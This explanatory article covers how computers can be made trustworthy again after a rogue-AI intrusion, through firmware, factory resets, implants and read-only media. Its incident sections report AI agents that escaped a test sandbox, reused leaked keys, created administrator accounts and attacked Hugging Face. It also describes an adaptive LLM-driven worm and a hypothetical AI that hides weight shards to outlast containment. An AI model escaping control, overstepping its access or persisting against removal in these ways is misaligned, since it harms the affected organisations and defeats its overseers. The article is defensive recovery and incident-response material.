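# Recovering trustworthy computing after a rogue-AI incident by rebuilding from read-only firmware and media

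## The incident and the computers it leaves behind

Recovery after a rogue-AI incident means making computers trustworthy again after an AI has broken into them. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and against the people trying to stop it. Security teams have long dealt with a small version of this problem, since any company that suffers a serious intrusion must decide which of its machines it can keep using. In the harder, large-scale version, the AI has entered a substantial share of the world's networked computers, and governments and companies have since switched it off or cut its connections.

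After the incident, nobody knows which computers to trust. A laptop that the AI altered may look and behave exactly like one it never touched. A virus scanner run on the laptop reads the disk through the laptop's operating system and shows its results on the laptop's screen, and the AI may have changed either. A second computer can inspect the first, provided that somebody has a reason to trust the second. Normally such a computer is easy to find at the manufacturer or in a shop. If the intrusion also reached the manufacturer and the shop's suppliers, trust has to start from things that the AI could not have changed.

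The aim is a clean machine, one with no code or data that the attacker placed or altered. A clean machine is not necessarily secure. It may still have exploitable bugs, and an attacker still at large can break in again within an hour of its going back online.

### The layers of a computer

A personal computer holds software in several places, most of which its owner never sees. Firmware is software stored in a device's own chips, and it runs before or beneath all other software, including the operating system. Some firmware is in memory that no program can change. Most is in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power and which software can rewrite, so that manufacturers can fix bugs after the sale. Disks and network cards have their own processors and firmware.

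| Layer, from the bottom up | Where it sits | What normally changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and other chips | Circuits in silicon | Nothing after manufacture |
| Boot ROM | Permanent memory inside a chip | Nothing after manufacture |
| Main firmware (BIOS or UEFI) | Flash chip on the main board | The manufacturer's update program |
| Device firmware | Flash inside disks, network cards and other parts | Update programs from each part's maker, often never used |
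| Bootloader | Disk | Installing or updating the operating system |
| Operating system | Disk | Updates and administrators |
| Applications | Disk | Users and automatic updates |
| Data | Disk, removable media, remote servers | Every program with permission to write |

When someone presses the power button, the main memory is empty, and the processor's circuits fetch their first instructions from a fixed location. On many recent chips that location is the boot ROM. Many older PCs have none, and the processor goes straight to the flash chip. The boot ROM only finds the main firmware, checks its digital signature on some machines, and hands over control. The main firmware sets up the memory and looks for attached devices, which have meanwhile started from their own firmware. It then reads the bootloader, a short program that fetches the operating system, from the disk. The bootloader reads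 the kernel, the core of the operating system, from the disk and starts it. The kernel loads the drivers and background services, and then the applications, which open the data.

At each handover, the code already running determines what runs next, and the new code cannot independently check what happened before it started. If an attacker has altered the main firmware, it can let the kernel load normally and then change a few bytes of it in memory. The file on the disk is unchanged, so a scanner that compares it with the vendor's original finds no difference. An altered disk controller can do much the same by returning the original file to the scanner and a different one at start-up. The operating system therefore has to trust the bootloader, the bootloader has to trust the firmware, and all of them have to trust the disk.

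A root of trust is the component that all other checks depend on and that nothing else checks. The trusted computing base is the larger set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. On an ordinary laptop, it includes tens of millions of lines of code. An implant is malicious code hidden in firmware or hardware. Implants matter to recovery because they give an attacker persistence, the ability to survive a restart, a wipe or a reinstallation. Both criminals and intelligence services have used firmware implants.

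### How far AI intrusions have gone

No AI has taken over a large share of the world's computers, but two pieces of evidence from 2026 show which parts of that scenario are already real.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, built around an openly downloadable language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so administrators could stop them by patching the bugs those attacks used. This one examined each target and worked out an attack for it. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, on a sealed network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, all seeded with common security flaws. On average it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines,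 or 70 percent of the network, and installed working copies of itself on 20.4, or about 62 percent. (The paper gives the first share as 73.8 percent, which is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws the worm found rather than by the 33 machines.) The longest chain of copies reached seven generations from the starting point.

The network was deliberately weak, so these rates are a poor guide to what would happen at a well-run company. The worm's design is more informative. It needed no outside AI service that a provider could switch off, because infected machines with graphics processors ran the model and answered queries from infected machines that could not run it. It also read published advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. This matters for recovery because a computer restored from old, untouched installation discs is clean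 but still has every flaw in its software that has been published since the discs were made.

The researchers left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a study of hidden compromise in AI agents, therefore treats the experiment as better evidence of adaptation than of stealth. It adds that isolating machines, dividing networks, revoking credentials and patching would still block the worm's paths. These measures limit the worm's spread but do not clean machines that are already infected.

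The second piece of evidence is a real intrusion from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software bugs, with some safeguards switched off. The models worked as agents, able to run programs and pursue a task over many steps. They went looking for the answers on the internet, escaped their sealed test environment through an unknown flaw in an internal service, and used leaked credentials to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and gained administrator-level control of one cluster, a group of machines managed as a unit. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 agents had found one another on an improvised message board, and roughly 700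 joined the attack. They were after a test score, and OpenAI could end the runs by shutting down the workloads, so this was a much milder case than a rogue AI fighting its own removal.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution. It also reported that its software supply chain (the packages and system images it builds and publishes) was verified clean, though the disclosure gives no method. To reconstruct the attack, its staff had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. They ran an open-weight model on their own machines because the commercial models they first tried refused to process the attack code.

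Hugging Face rebuilt around a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a reprint of a news report. OpenAI's agents had scattered code from their security test across the systems, and much of it looked like a rootkit, malware that hides itself from the operating system. Hugging Face's staff often could not tell the test code from a real rootkit, so they rebuilt any system they had doubts about from a clean image, a stored copy of a complete software installation. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, turned this into general advice to rebuild from known-good images in preference to reconstructing an agent's steps from evidence that may be partly hallucinated. Its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked, along with immutable infrastructure, in which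 servers are never repaired in place but replaced from a fixed image.

The agents had also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised, and began a full rebuild of the affected cluster, its database and its storage.

As the two companies describe them, neither clean-up went below the operating system. That was reasonable given what the agents were trying to do, but it depended on conditions that a worldwide incident would remove. Both companies had images they trusted, working suppliers, an internet to download from, and outside specialists whose own computers were not suspect.

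### Containment, neutralisation and recovery

The US standards agency NIST divides incident handling into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies much the same sequence to AI incidents. Responders detect and verify the incident, contain and neutralise the AI, and then recover. The framework covers cases in which regaining control is extremely costly but still possible. Where regaining control is impossible, it offers only preparation.

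Containment, in this scheme, means withholding the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power that an AI needs to operate. The mildest measures are confined to a single facility. The next level closes cloud regions or large parts of the network, and the most severe shuts down power and production, accepting catastrophic harm to the public. Containment only stops an AI from acting freely. The AI can survive all of these measures in a dormant state, and removing it is a separate task called neutralisation.

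Gruetzemacher's central warning is that if authorities relax containment before they have neutralised the AI, the threat returns at nearly its earlier strength. Something similar happened on a smaller scale at OpenAI in early July. Agents had taken over an internal software service in late June, and OpenAI noticed on 5 July, after the service had failed. Over two days, staff took the compromised installation offline, revoked credentials and blocked the vulnerable paths. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI reports that on 8 July agents were on the public internet again, having found a different flaw in the same service, and that over the following days they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had repaired the known flaw but left in place the capable agents and the conditions that had led them to look for flaws.

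A deliberate adversary could prepare for its own return. In Gruetzemacher's example, an AI splits its weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained model, into pieces and hides them on many consumer devices. It also leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When governments are reported to be lifting their restrictions, the program gathers the pieces and restarts the AI, which now has the experience of one failed attempt. The paper concedes that such a system might be extremely slow, and the AI would first have to steal credentials for a great many devices. This is a thought experiment, but it shows why a quiet network is weak evidence that the AI has gone, since an AI waiting for containment to end has good reason to stay quiet.

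Two of the paper's proposals concern the computers themselves. The first is that systems should restart in a safe mode, a restricted state for diagnosis, and that AI data centres in particular might get special start-up modes designed for this kind of incident. On an ordinary machine, however, a safe mode is software that starts after the firmware, so it cannot establish that the firmware or hardware beneath it is trustworthy. The second is to replace the network and computing infrastructure. Gruetzemacher thinks this would give nearly complete confidence that the threat is gone, but that it is unlikely to happen unless the damage is already close to existential. He also wants containment to continue until responders have verified that the AI is gone, but the paper describes no way to check a particular computer.

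The more drastic containment options would make that checking harder. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research institute RAND, examines three that the United States might conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. They are meant for the extreme case of an AI that has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of government. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) put a similar scenario to a simulated National Security Council four times in *Infinite Potential*.

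One option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Other nuclear powers could mistake the attack for a first strike. The effect on computers is also highly uncertain, because buildings shield their contents. Metal siding without windows, for example, cuts the field about tenfold. This is very bad for recovery, because the pulse might wreck the power grid and a great deal of exposed equipment while sparing well-shielded data centres, where a large model is most likely to be running.

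A second option is to shut down the internet, by interfering with the systems that direct traffic and look up names or by physically disconnecting the main exchange points. None of these methods would shut it down completely. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run the root servers of the naming system. If those servers were shut down, most lookups would fail within about a day, but an AI could still use numerical addresses, which humans seldom know by heart. Disabling the ten or twenty largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables might disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. Vermeer states that a shutdown contains the AI without eradicating it, and that people would then have to organise the eradication without the internet. They would also lose the usual sources of clean software, since manufacturers now deliver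 nearly all installers, firmware updates and security patches online.

The third option is to send other programs after the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves everywhere and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would look for it on infected machines and delete it. Vermeer considers these more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. Both would spread by breaking into computers. A machine they had passed through would contain code from two intruders, and its owner would have to trust without proof that the second was harmless. Vermeer treats even a built-in off switch for the vermin as optional, partly because recovery might be a secondary concern at that stage.

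### What an AI could leave behind

After responders cut off the AI, four kinds of remains can bring it back or allow its work to continue. They require different searches and remedies.

An AI that can run on rented or stolen computers can leave full copies of its weights in data centres, on private servers or on unplugged disks. One argument holds that these copies are the easy part of the problem because a powerful model's weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, and running it at a useful speed takes expensive and fairly conspicuous hardware. Investigators could search the limited number of places with such hardware for very large files of the right kind.

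The argument has some force, but it depends on the model. The worm in the Toronto experiment ran on one graphics processor, which many gaming PCs and small offices have. A large model is also easier to store than to run. A terabyte split across 10,000 devices takes up 100 megabytes on each, about as much as a short phone video, although an AI that expected to lose some of the devices would have to store several copies of each piece. Searches also miss things, even under favourable conditions. OpenAI was working inside its own data centres with its own records, and by 23 July it had shut down all known workloads of the model family behind the July attack. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version, which had been receiving little traffic.

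A foothold is a fragment of code, or just a changed setting, that lets an outsider back into a machine. It may take up a few kilobytes, and it can sit in a router or printer that could never run a language model. The AI need not be on the machine, because a foothold can fetch it again or let it use the machine from elsewhere. This is the main reply to the argument that small devices are safe because the AI cannot fit on them. Guan and colleagues built this arrangement by having weak devices send their queries to infected machines with graphics processors.

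The reply is limited, because a foothold can fetch the AI only if a copy survives and the connection to it is open. If responders really had destroyed every copy, the footholds could not bring that AI back, though they would still give access to anyone else who found them. Searching for weights can therefore reduce the chance that the AI returns, but it cannot show whether a particular computer is clean.

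An intruder with a valid administrator password or signing key does not need malicious code on the machine. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the internal service. The key still worked, and they used it to make themselves administrators. OpenAI notes that they did not need a persistent implant because they could create new credentials at will. Reinstalling every server would not have kept them out if the new servers still accepted the old key.

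Altered data can do similar damage. Earlier in July, agents had planted their own image in the service's store under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. A machine that automatically reinstalled from that image would have installed the agents' software. Clean-up crews depend heavily on stored images and backups, so an AI that expected a clean-up would have good reason to tamper with them first.

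Someone whom the AI has persuaded, paid or blackmailed can keep a copy of it offline, plug in an infected drive, or approve a false update with a genuine key. Gruetzemacher lists persuasion as one way a contained AI might resist removal. Nothing done to a computer removes this risk. Recovery teams can only limit it, by ensuring that no single person's word, machine or key is enough to certify anything as clean.

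### Wipe, reflash, rebuild, replace

Recovery crews have four remedies for the machines themselves, listed here from least to most expensive. Wiping a computer means erasing its storage, reflashing it means rewriting its firmware, rebuilding it means recreating its software from a trusted starting point, and replacing it means discarding the hardware. Crews usually combine these remedies, and a rebuild normally begins with a wipe.

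Wiping, reflashing, rebuilding and replacing a computer each rely on something that the remedy doesn't change. In a wipe, the disk's own controller erases the data and reports that it has finished, so the owner has to trust the controller's firmware. Reflashing usually relies on the firmware already on the machine to install the new version, and altered firmware can skip the installation and still report success. A rebuild normally starts from a reference copy, which is a copy of the software known to be authentic, and is only as trustworthy as that copy and the tools that turn it into a running system. A replacement computer comes with firmware installed at a factory, using computers that were also connected to the internet and could have been compromised too.

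All four can also succeed at first and then be undone by reinfection, in which a cleaned machine is compromised again through a missed device, restored data or an unrepaired bug. A household that replaces its laptop but keeps its old router leaves an obvious way back in, as does a company that rebuilds every server and then restores last month's backup without examining it.

The order of cost holds for a single computer in normal times, but it can change with the device and the circumstances. Reflashing a cheap camera may take a technician an hour, if the maker offers a tool for it at all, and a new camera costs less than that hour of labor. Reflashing makes more sense for a power station's control system, because a replacement may take months to arrive and the station cannot wait that long. After a worldwide incident, everyone would want new hardware at once, from factories that had not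 yet cleaned their own machines. Most owners would therefore have to start with the cheapest remedy, the wipe, which on a phone or home computer is usually a factory reset.

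## What a factory reset removes and what survives it

A factory reset is a built-in function that returns a device to roughly the state it was in when new. People selling a phone want their messages and passwords gone before the buyer gets it, and people buying a used one want to know that the seller left no spyware on it. *Thinking of selling your old phone?* (2015), a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge University's security researchers, gives both as reasons to clean a phone. Most makers' resets serve the first purpose far better than the second. After a rogue-AI incident, nearly every owner would be in the buyer's position, needing to know that the device held no hostile software, even if it had never changed hands.

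Erasing data and removing foreign code are different jobs, and a reset can do either without the other. It can erase every photo on a phone but leave an implant in the firmware. It can also disable malware by deleting the index entries that point to it, which leaves the malware's bytes on the chip. Those bytes are harmless unless something on the device reads them back, which malicious code that survived elsewhere on the device could do. An AI that had hidden small pieces of its weights on many phones would also benefit from resets that leave data behind.

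### What happens during a reset

An Android phone's storage is divided into partitions, which the system treats as separate disks. Some hold code, such as the bootloader, Android itself and a small recovery system, and others hold the owner's data. Simon and Anderson, in *Security Analysis of Android Factory Resets* (2015), traced what happens when the owner chooses a reset in the settings menu. Android first wipes the storage for photos and videos, but only if the owner has ticked a box for it. The phone then restarts into the recovery system, which wipes the partition holding the apps' private files and passwords. Finally, Android starts again with no data and shows the welcome screen. The phone doesn't fetch a new copy of Android at any point, so malware in the code partitions survives the reset.

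Choosing "Reset this PC" on a Windows PC reinstalls the operating system. The machine restarts into a recovery environment, a cut-down copy of Windows that usually has its own partition on the same disk. The recovery environment removes the old installation and builds a new one, either from Windows files already on the disk or from a download of about four gigabytes. Older PCs copied back an image that the manufacturer had put on a hidden recovery partition. Neither method rewrites the firmware, and a reset may not reformat the small partition that holds the bootloader. BlackLotus, malware that criminals have sold, installs itself on that partition. In 2023 Microsoft told owners of infected machines to reformat both that partition and the one with Windows on it.

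On a typical home router, a long press on the reset button makes the running firmware erase the saved settings and restart, but the firmware itself stays. A firmware update replaces the firmware and usually keeps the settings. In 2025 the monitoring company GreyNoise found thousands of ASUS routers on which attackers had switched on remote login through the router's own settings. Updating the firmware left that access in place, while a factory reset removed it. An owner who suspects tampering with both the firmware and the settings has to update and reset, preferably updating first, because altered firmware could tamper with the fresh settings. Cisco (2025) gives the same order for its firewalls, followed by configuring the device from scratch with new passwords, certificates and keys.

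In all these cases, software already on the device carries out the reset. As with reflashing, an attacker who controls that software can make it skip the reset and report success, so a normal-looking welcome screen is no evidence that the device is clean. Downloading files from the manufacturer doesn't solve this, because the compromised software controls how they are used. Holding down hardware keys at start-up bypasses a compromised copy of Android or Windows by starting the recovery system instead, but it doesn't bypass a compromised bootloader or recovery system.

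False reports of success also happen without any attacker. One phone in Simon and Anderson's sample, a Motorola Razr I, accepted the secure deletion command, returned no error and deleted nothing.

### Erasing the owner's data

Flash chips cannot overwrite data in place. When a program saves a new version of a file, the storage controller writes it to a fresh block and marks the old block for later erasure. Controllers also keep spare blocks, invisible to the operating system, to replace worn ones. A reset reliably removes old data only if it commands the controller to erase the blocks.

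On many early Android phones, a factory reset did not properly erase the user's data. In 2014, Simon and Anderson bought used phones, filled each partition with recognisable patterns, ran the reset and searched for what remained. They reported on 21 phones from five makers, running Android versions 2.3 to 4.3. They estimated that up to 500 million phones might not properly erase the partition that holds passwords, and up to 630 million might not properly erase the internal storage for photos and videos. For these estimates they assumed that each model in the sample represented an equal share of the world's phones, which they acknowledge is untrue. They observed the failures directly, however, and recovered Google login tokens from every phone with a flawed reset. In 80 percent of cases these included the master token, which gives access to most of a user's Google data. When they tried using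 the token on a phone of their own after a reset, the phone began synchronising the old contacts and email again.

A factory reset on older Android phones could leave data on the chip. Android 2.3 used a command that only marked the data as no longer needed. Version 4.0 introduced a secure command, but many phones upgraded to it lacked the driver to pass the command on, so Android fell back on the insecure method. Encrypted phones were also vulnerable, because a flawed reset left the encrypted key on the chip and an attacker could usually find the four- to six-digit PIN protecting it by trying every possibility. These results are now dated, since Google has required encryption on all new phones from Android 10 (2019), and newer phones protect the key with dedicated hardware.

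For storage in general, the reference in the United States is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), known as SP 800-88 Revision 2, which replaced an edition of 2014. NIST defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. The guidelines distinguish three methods:

- *Clear* removes data through the ordinary interface, for example by overwriting or by a factory reset. It stops someone with normal software tools from recovering the data.
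- *Purge* aims to defeat a well-equipped laboratory, for example with commands that make the drive erase all its blocks.
- *Destroy* means shredding, melting or burning the medium.

Clearing a solid-state disk may be inadequate, mainly because of its spare blocks. Simon and Anderson found that a single overwrite of a whole partition defeated every recovery method they tried, but they warned that old data could remain in the spare area, where the phone's software could not reach it. Cryptographic erasure avoids this problem. The drive encrypts everything from its first use, then destroys the key to make all the data unreadable, including any in the spare blocks. This takes seconds, but the owner has to trust that the controller used a good key and kept no copy.

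SP 800-88 is a standard for confidentiality. A drive can meet all its requirements for purging and still have altered firmware, because the erase commands act on stored data and don't change the controller's program. Destroying the drive is the only way to dispose of both the data and the firmware.

### Where foreign code has survived a wipe

The best-known hiding place is the flash chip that holds the computer's main firmware. In 2018 the security company ESET reported LoJax, the first implant of this kind found in a real attack, and attributed it to a Russian group known as Sednit or Fancy Bear. LoJax put a small program back on the Windows disk at every start, so neither reinstalling Windows nor fitting a new disk removed LoJax. While investigating altered copies of the anti-theft product LoJack, ESET had found tools for reading and rewriting firmware on the victims' machines. ESET advised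 rewriting the chip with clean firmware from the manufacturer or, if that was impossible, replacing the main board.

Kaspersky, another security company, found MoonBounce in 2021 when its firmware scanner flagged a single computer. MoonBounce altered an existing part of the firmware and then worked only in memory, so examining the disk would not have revealed it. In 2022 Kaspersky described CosmicStrand, an implant it had found in the firmware of private individuals' older Gigabyte and ASUS motherboards, but it could not establish how the implant got there. The Chinese company Qihoo 360 had examined an earlier version in 2017, on a machine whose owner had apparently bought the motherboard second-hand. The remedy for both implants is again to rewrite the chip.

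In 2015 Kaspersky reported that the Equation Group, which outside researchers widely link to the US National Security Agency, had a module for reprogramming the firmware of more than a dozen brands of hard disk. The altered firmware survived formatting and could keep a hidden storage area. Replacing the disk removes the implant. Kaspersky discovered the module among the group's other malware and found it on very few machines. It said drives commonly had commands for writing firmware but none for reading it back, which made scanning disks for such implants practically impossible. The small number of known cases is therefore poor evidence of how common disk implants are.

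Many servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or reinstall the server remotely, even when the server is switched off. In 2021 the Iranian company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, an implant in the management controllers of Hewlett Packard servers that attackers had used to wipe the servers' disks. The implant blocked firmware updates but faked their installation, then displayed the new version number. Amnpardaz noted that the login page still had the older version's design, and it had to develop its own tool to read the firmware actually on the controller. Because an ordinary update could not reliably remove the implant, an owner would have to write the chip another way or replace the board.

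Recovery and system partitions are easier targets, because any program with full control of the operating system may be able to write to them. The Android malware xHelper became notorious around 2020 for coming back after factory resets. Kaspersky found that on older phones it gained full control and copied itself into the system partition, which a reset does not change. Reinstalling the phone's complete firmware removed it, but the official firmware for some cheap phones already contained malware that could download xHelper again.

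### Firewalls, gateways and mail filters

The most detailed recent evidence comes from network appliances, the devices that companies put between their network and the internet. They run the manufacturer's software, which the owner can rarely inspect.

In early 2024, attackers were breaking into Ivanti Connect Secure, a gateway that employees use to reach their company's network from outside. *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure*, a joint advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in four other countries, reported that Ivanti's integrity checker had missed compromises in several investigations. The checker looks for files that differ from the originals, but it found no mismatches on appliances that contained the attackers' remote-control programs. Some attackers had overwritten files and changed timestamps to make the appliances look clean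 again.

CISA researchers then installed the free virtual version of the appliance on a closed network, broke in through the same flaws and gained full control. Their access survived factory resets and upgrades, and the integrity checkers reported a clean installation. The surviving code was in an encrypted partition that owners cannot ordinarily open, so administrators had no practical way to compare it with an original. CISA advised owners to assume that a sophisticated attacker could remain dormant on a reset appliance for any length of time.

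Ivanti objected that nobody had seen the laboratory technique in a real attack, and that an attacker who tried it remotely would lose the connection to the appliance. The security company Mandiant had seen real attackers try to survive a factory reset, but the attempt failed because their malware did not allow for a change of encryption key. Ivanti's objection is fair as a point about the risk to an ordinary customer in 2024. It is less reassuring against an attacker who can test and correct its mistakes, and it does not show that the checker is reliable. When CISA (2025) analysed another piece of malware targeting Ivanti products a year later, it still recommended a factory reset "for the highest level of confidence", and for cloud and virtual systems a reset from an external image known to be clean.

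In 2025 Cisco found that attackers had altered ROMMON, the program that starts the operating system, on some of its ASA 5500-X firewalls. The change survived restarts and software upgrades. CISA's *ED 25-03*, an emergency directive of 25 September 2025, describes this as manipulation of read-only memory, but ROMMON can be rewritten. A Cisco notice about an earlier attack describes installing a new ROMMON image as a standard feature. Government agencies had asked Cisco to help investigate in May 2025. The attackers had disabled logging, intercepted administrators' commands and deliberately crashed devices to prevent diagnosis. As part of the investigation, firmware was extracted from infected firewalls and analysed. NCSC's *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), a report by Britain's cybersecurity agency, explains that the targeted models dated from 2012 and did not cryptographically check the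 software that runs early in start-up. Newer models have secure boot, in which each stage runs the next only if it carries a valid signature.

The directive gave federal agencies until the end of the following day to send CISA a copy of the memory of every public-facing ASA firewall. Agencies had to disconnect compromised devices without powering them off, to preserve evidence. They also had to retire models whose support ended by 30 September, even if CISA found nothing wrong with them. For owners who kept their firewalls, Cisco released software that checks ROMMON at startup, removes the alteration seen in these attacks and restarts the device. This is a good remedy for a known implant, but a different implant could in principle disable the check, because ROMMON runs before the software that inspects it.

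Secure boot did not keep the newer models safe for long. In April 2026, CISA (2026) and NCSC published an analysis of FIRESTARTER, an implant on Cisco's Firepower and Secure Firewall devices that survives both patching and restarts. According to Cisco, the attackers got in before customers installed the September 2025 fixes. Patching the firewall afterwards closed the original way in, but the attackers no longer needed it because the implant was still there. SecurityWeek reports that one infected firewall belonged to a US federal agency.

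Cisco's research group, Talos, found that when the device shuts down normally, the FIRESTARTER implant saves a copy of itself and adds an entry to the list of programs to run at start-up. After the restart it deletes the copy and restores the list, so an examination of the disk would show nothing most of the time. The restart command therefore preserves the implant, but pulling out the power cord removes it because it has no chance to save a copy. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, ordered providers to patch their firewalls and then physically unplug them. Cisco regards unplugging as a stopgap that may corrupt the disk. It recommends reimaging the device, which replaces all its software, and treating every setting, password and key on a compromised firewall as untrustworthy.

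Barracuda went further in 2023 and told customers to replace the hardware. Attackers had been exploiting its Email Security Gateway, an appliance that filters email, since October 2022. Barracuda discovered them in May 2023 and began issuing patches, but Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) report in *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* that the attackers quickly altered their malware and added new ways of staying on the appliances. The replacement notice of 6 June covered every compromised appliance, whatever patches it had.

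Barracuda could have restored the appliances from their recovery partitions instead of replacing them. In TechTarget's *Chinese nation-state actor behind Barracuda ESG attacks*, Austin Larsen of Mandiant, which investigated the attacks, said Barracuda chose not to because the attackers were sophisticated and it could not see into all the affected appliances. Nobody had reported an implant in the recovery partition. Barracuda's security chief told Cybersecurity Dive that the patch had fully fixed the original flaw and that replacement was a precaution. Barracuda could afford this precaution because the attack had affected only 5 percent of active appliances and it could supply new ones free of charge.

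New hardware did not completely solve the problem either. TechTarget later reported Mandiant's finding that the attackers had anticipated the replacements and put further backdoors on selected targets. They hid one of these, Depthcharge, in the appliance's configuration database, so a customer who exported the old settings and loaded them into the new appliance could transfer the backdoor too.

### What a reset would need to guarantee a clean device

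For a reset to guarantee a clean device, it has to meet three conditions:

1. The program in charge of the reset must run from memory that no software on the device could have changed, or from a separate clean machine with direct access to the storage chips.
2. It must replace, or reliably check, everything writable that can affect what the device runs. This includes the main firmware, the firmware of disks and other parts, any management controller, every partition and the start-up settings.
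3. The new software must come from outside the device, and the program in charge must be able to tell that it is authentic.

Even then, the owner has to trust the chips themselves, and reinfection through an unrepaired flaw or restored settings remains possible.

| Device and type of reset | What runs the reset | Source of the new software | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home router, reset button | Firmware already running | None, only default settings | All firmware |
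| Android phone, settings menu | Android and its recovery partition | None, the phone keeps its copy | Android, bootloader, firmware |
| Windows PC, local reset | Recovery environment on the disk | Windows files on the disk | All firmware |
| Windows PC, reinstallation from a USB stick | Main firmware, then the stick | The stick | All firmware |
| Virtual machine, redeployment | The host computer | A stored image | The host computer |
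| Chromebook, recovery from a USB stick | Write-protected firmware | The stick, with Google's signature | Write-protected firmware and the firmware of some parts |
| iPhone, restoration by cable from its lowest-level mode | Boot ROM | Apple, through a second computer | Boot ROM |

The iPhone comes closest to a complete reset. In its lowest-level recovery mode, code built permanently into the chip accepts only software signed by Apple, and the restore replaces both the operating system and the firmware. The computer connected to the phone passes the files along but cannot forge the signature. Apple's servers must approve each installation, so the procedure is of no use while they are offline or under suspicion. Recent Macs have a similar mode. Chromebooks also come close if nobody has removed the firmware's write protection. A redeployed virtual machine has no firmware chips of its own, but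 it is only as clean as its host and the stored image.

Ordinary PCs, most servers and nearly all routers fall well short. NIST SP 800-193 gives guidelines for firmware that can detect damage and restore itself, and researchers have designed protocols that let a device prove it has erased its memory, but an owner cannot count on finding either in an older machine. A technician can rewrite the main firmware without relying on it by clipping a cheap flash programmer onto the chip and running it from a second computer. The technician has to open the case and needs a clean second computer and an authentic copy of the firmware for that exact board. This method does not change the firmware in the disk or network card.

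## Read-only memory and read-only media

A reset can only be trusted if it starts from something that no software on the device could have changed. Manufacturers call several kinds of memory "read-only", but software can change some of them. In the strict sense, memory is read-only if software on the machine physically cannot change it. Memory that software has locked, or that accepts only signed updates, does not qualify, because an attacker may get around the lock or steal the signing key.

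### Grades of read-only memory

Mask ROM is the strictest form of read-only memory. The factory builds its contents into the chip's circuits, so changing them means making a different chip. Boot ROMs are usually mask ROM.

One-time fuses are tiny links that a chip can burn but never restore. They hold short items, such as the key that the boot ROM uses to check signatures. Software may be able to burn fuses that the factory left intact. In *State considered harmful*, Rutkowska (2015), the security researcher who founded the Qubes operating system project, did not know whether an Intel processor could burn its own fuses. She thought it would hardly matter, because an attacker could store only a very short secret there, and only once.

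A PC's main firmware is in flash memory. People often call the flash chip a "boot ROM", which Hudson's *spispy* (2019) describes as a misnomer. Many of these chips have a write-protect pin that a switch or screw can connect to ground. According to MrChromebox, a documentation site on replacing Chromebook firmware, the grounded pin directly protects only the chip's lock settings, and those settings protect the firmware. Grounding the pin therefore doesn't protect the firmware if the lock settings were never switched on.

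On many PCs the firmware locks the flash during start-up, and the lock lasts until the next restart. Code that runs before the lock is set can still write to the chip. Flash that accepts any update with a valid signature has the weakest protection.

| Memory | Who could still change it | How an owner could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | Nobody after manufacture | The chip maker's documentation, since few chips let owners read the ROM |
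| One-time fuses | Anyone able to burn the remaining fuses | A readout of the fuses, if the chip allows one |
| Flash with a switch or screw | Anyone who opens the case | Inspect the switch, attempt a write, then read the chip from outside |
| Flash locked until restart | Code that runs before the lock, or that exploits a bug in it | Attempt a write, though the result holds only for that session |
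| Flash that accepts signed updates | Anyone with the signing key or a way around the check | The maker's update instructions |

A technician can't rely on a suspect computer to report what is on its own flash, but can clip an external reader onto the chip. Hudson built such a reader from a small hobbyist circuit board, and *SPI flash* describes it copying a chip of several megabytes in about a minute. The copy shows what was on the chip when it was read but not whether software could change it later, so the technician also has to attempt a write.

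### Discs, tapes, sticks and paper

Storage media and the machines that read them need the same scrutiny. The lifetimes below are rough figures for good storage conditions. Many come from manufacturers' accelerated ageing tests, because the media have not existed for as long as they are claimed to last.

| Medium | What could change it later | Rough lifetime | Machines that read it |
|---|---|---|---|
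| Pressed CD or DVD | Nothing, short of physical damage | Several decades | External drives are still on sale, but few new laptops have one |
| Write-once disc | A burner can add to an open disc or spoil a closed one | Under ten years to several decades, depending on the dye | The same drives |
| Tape with a write tab | A drive whose firmware ignores the tab | 15 to 30 years | Drives of the same generation, and sometimes the next one or two |
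| USB stick | Any computer, or the stick's own controller | About ten years, less if worn or hot | Nearly every computer |
| Paper | Anyone who can swap the page | A century or more if acid-free | People and scanners |

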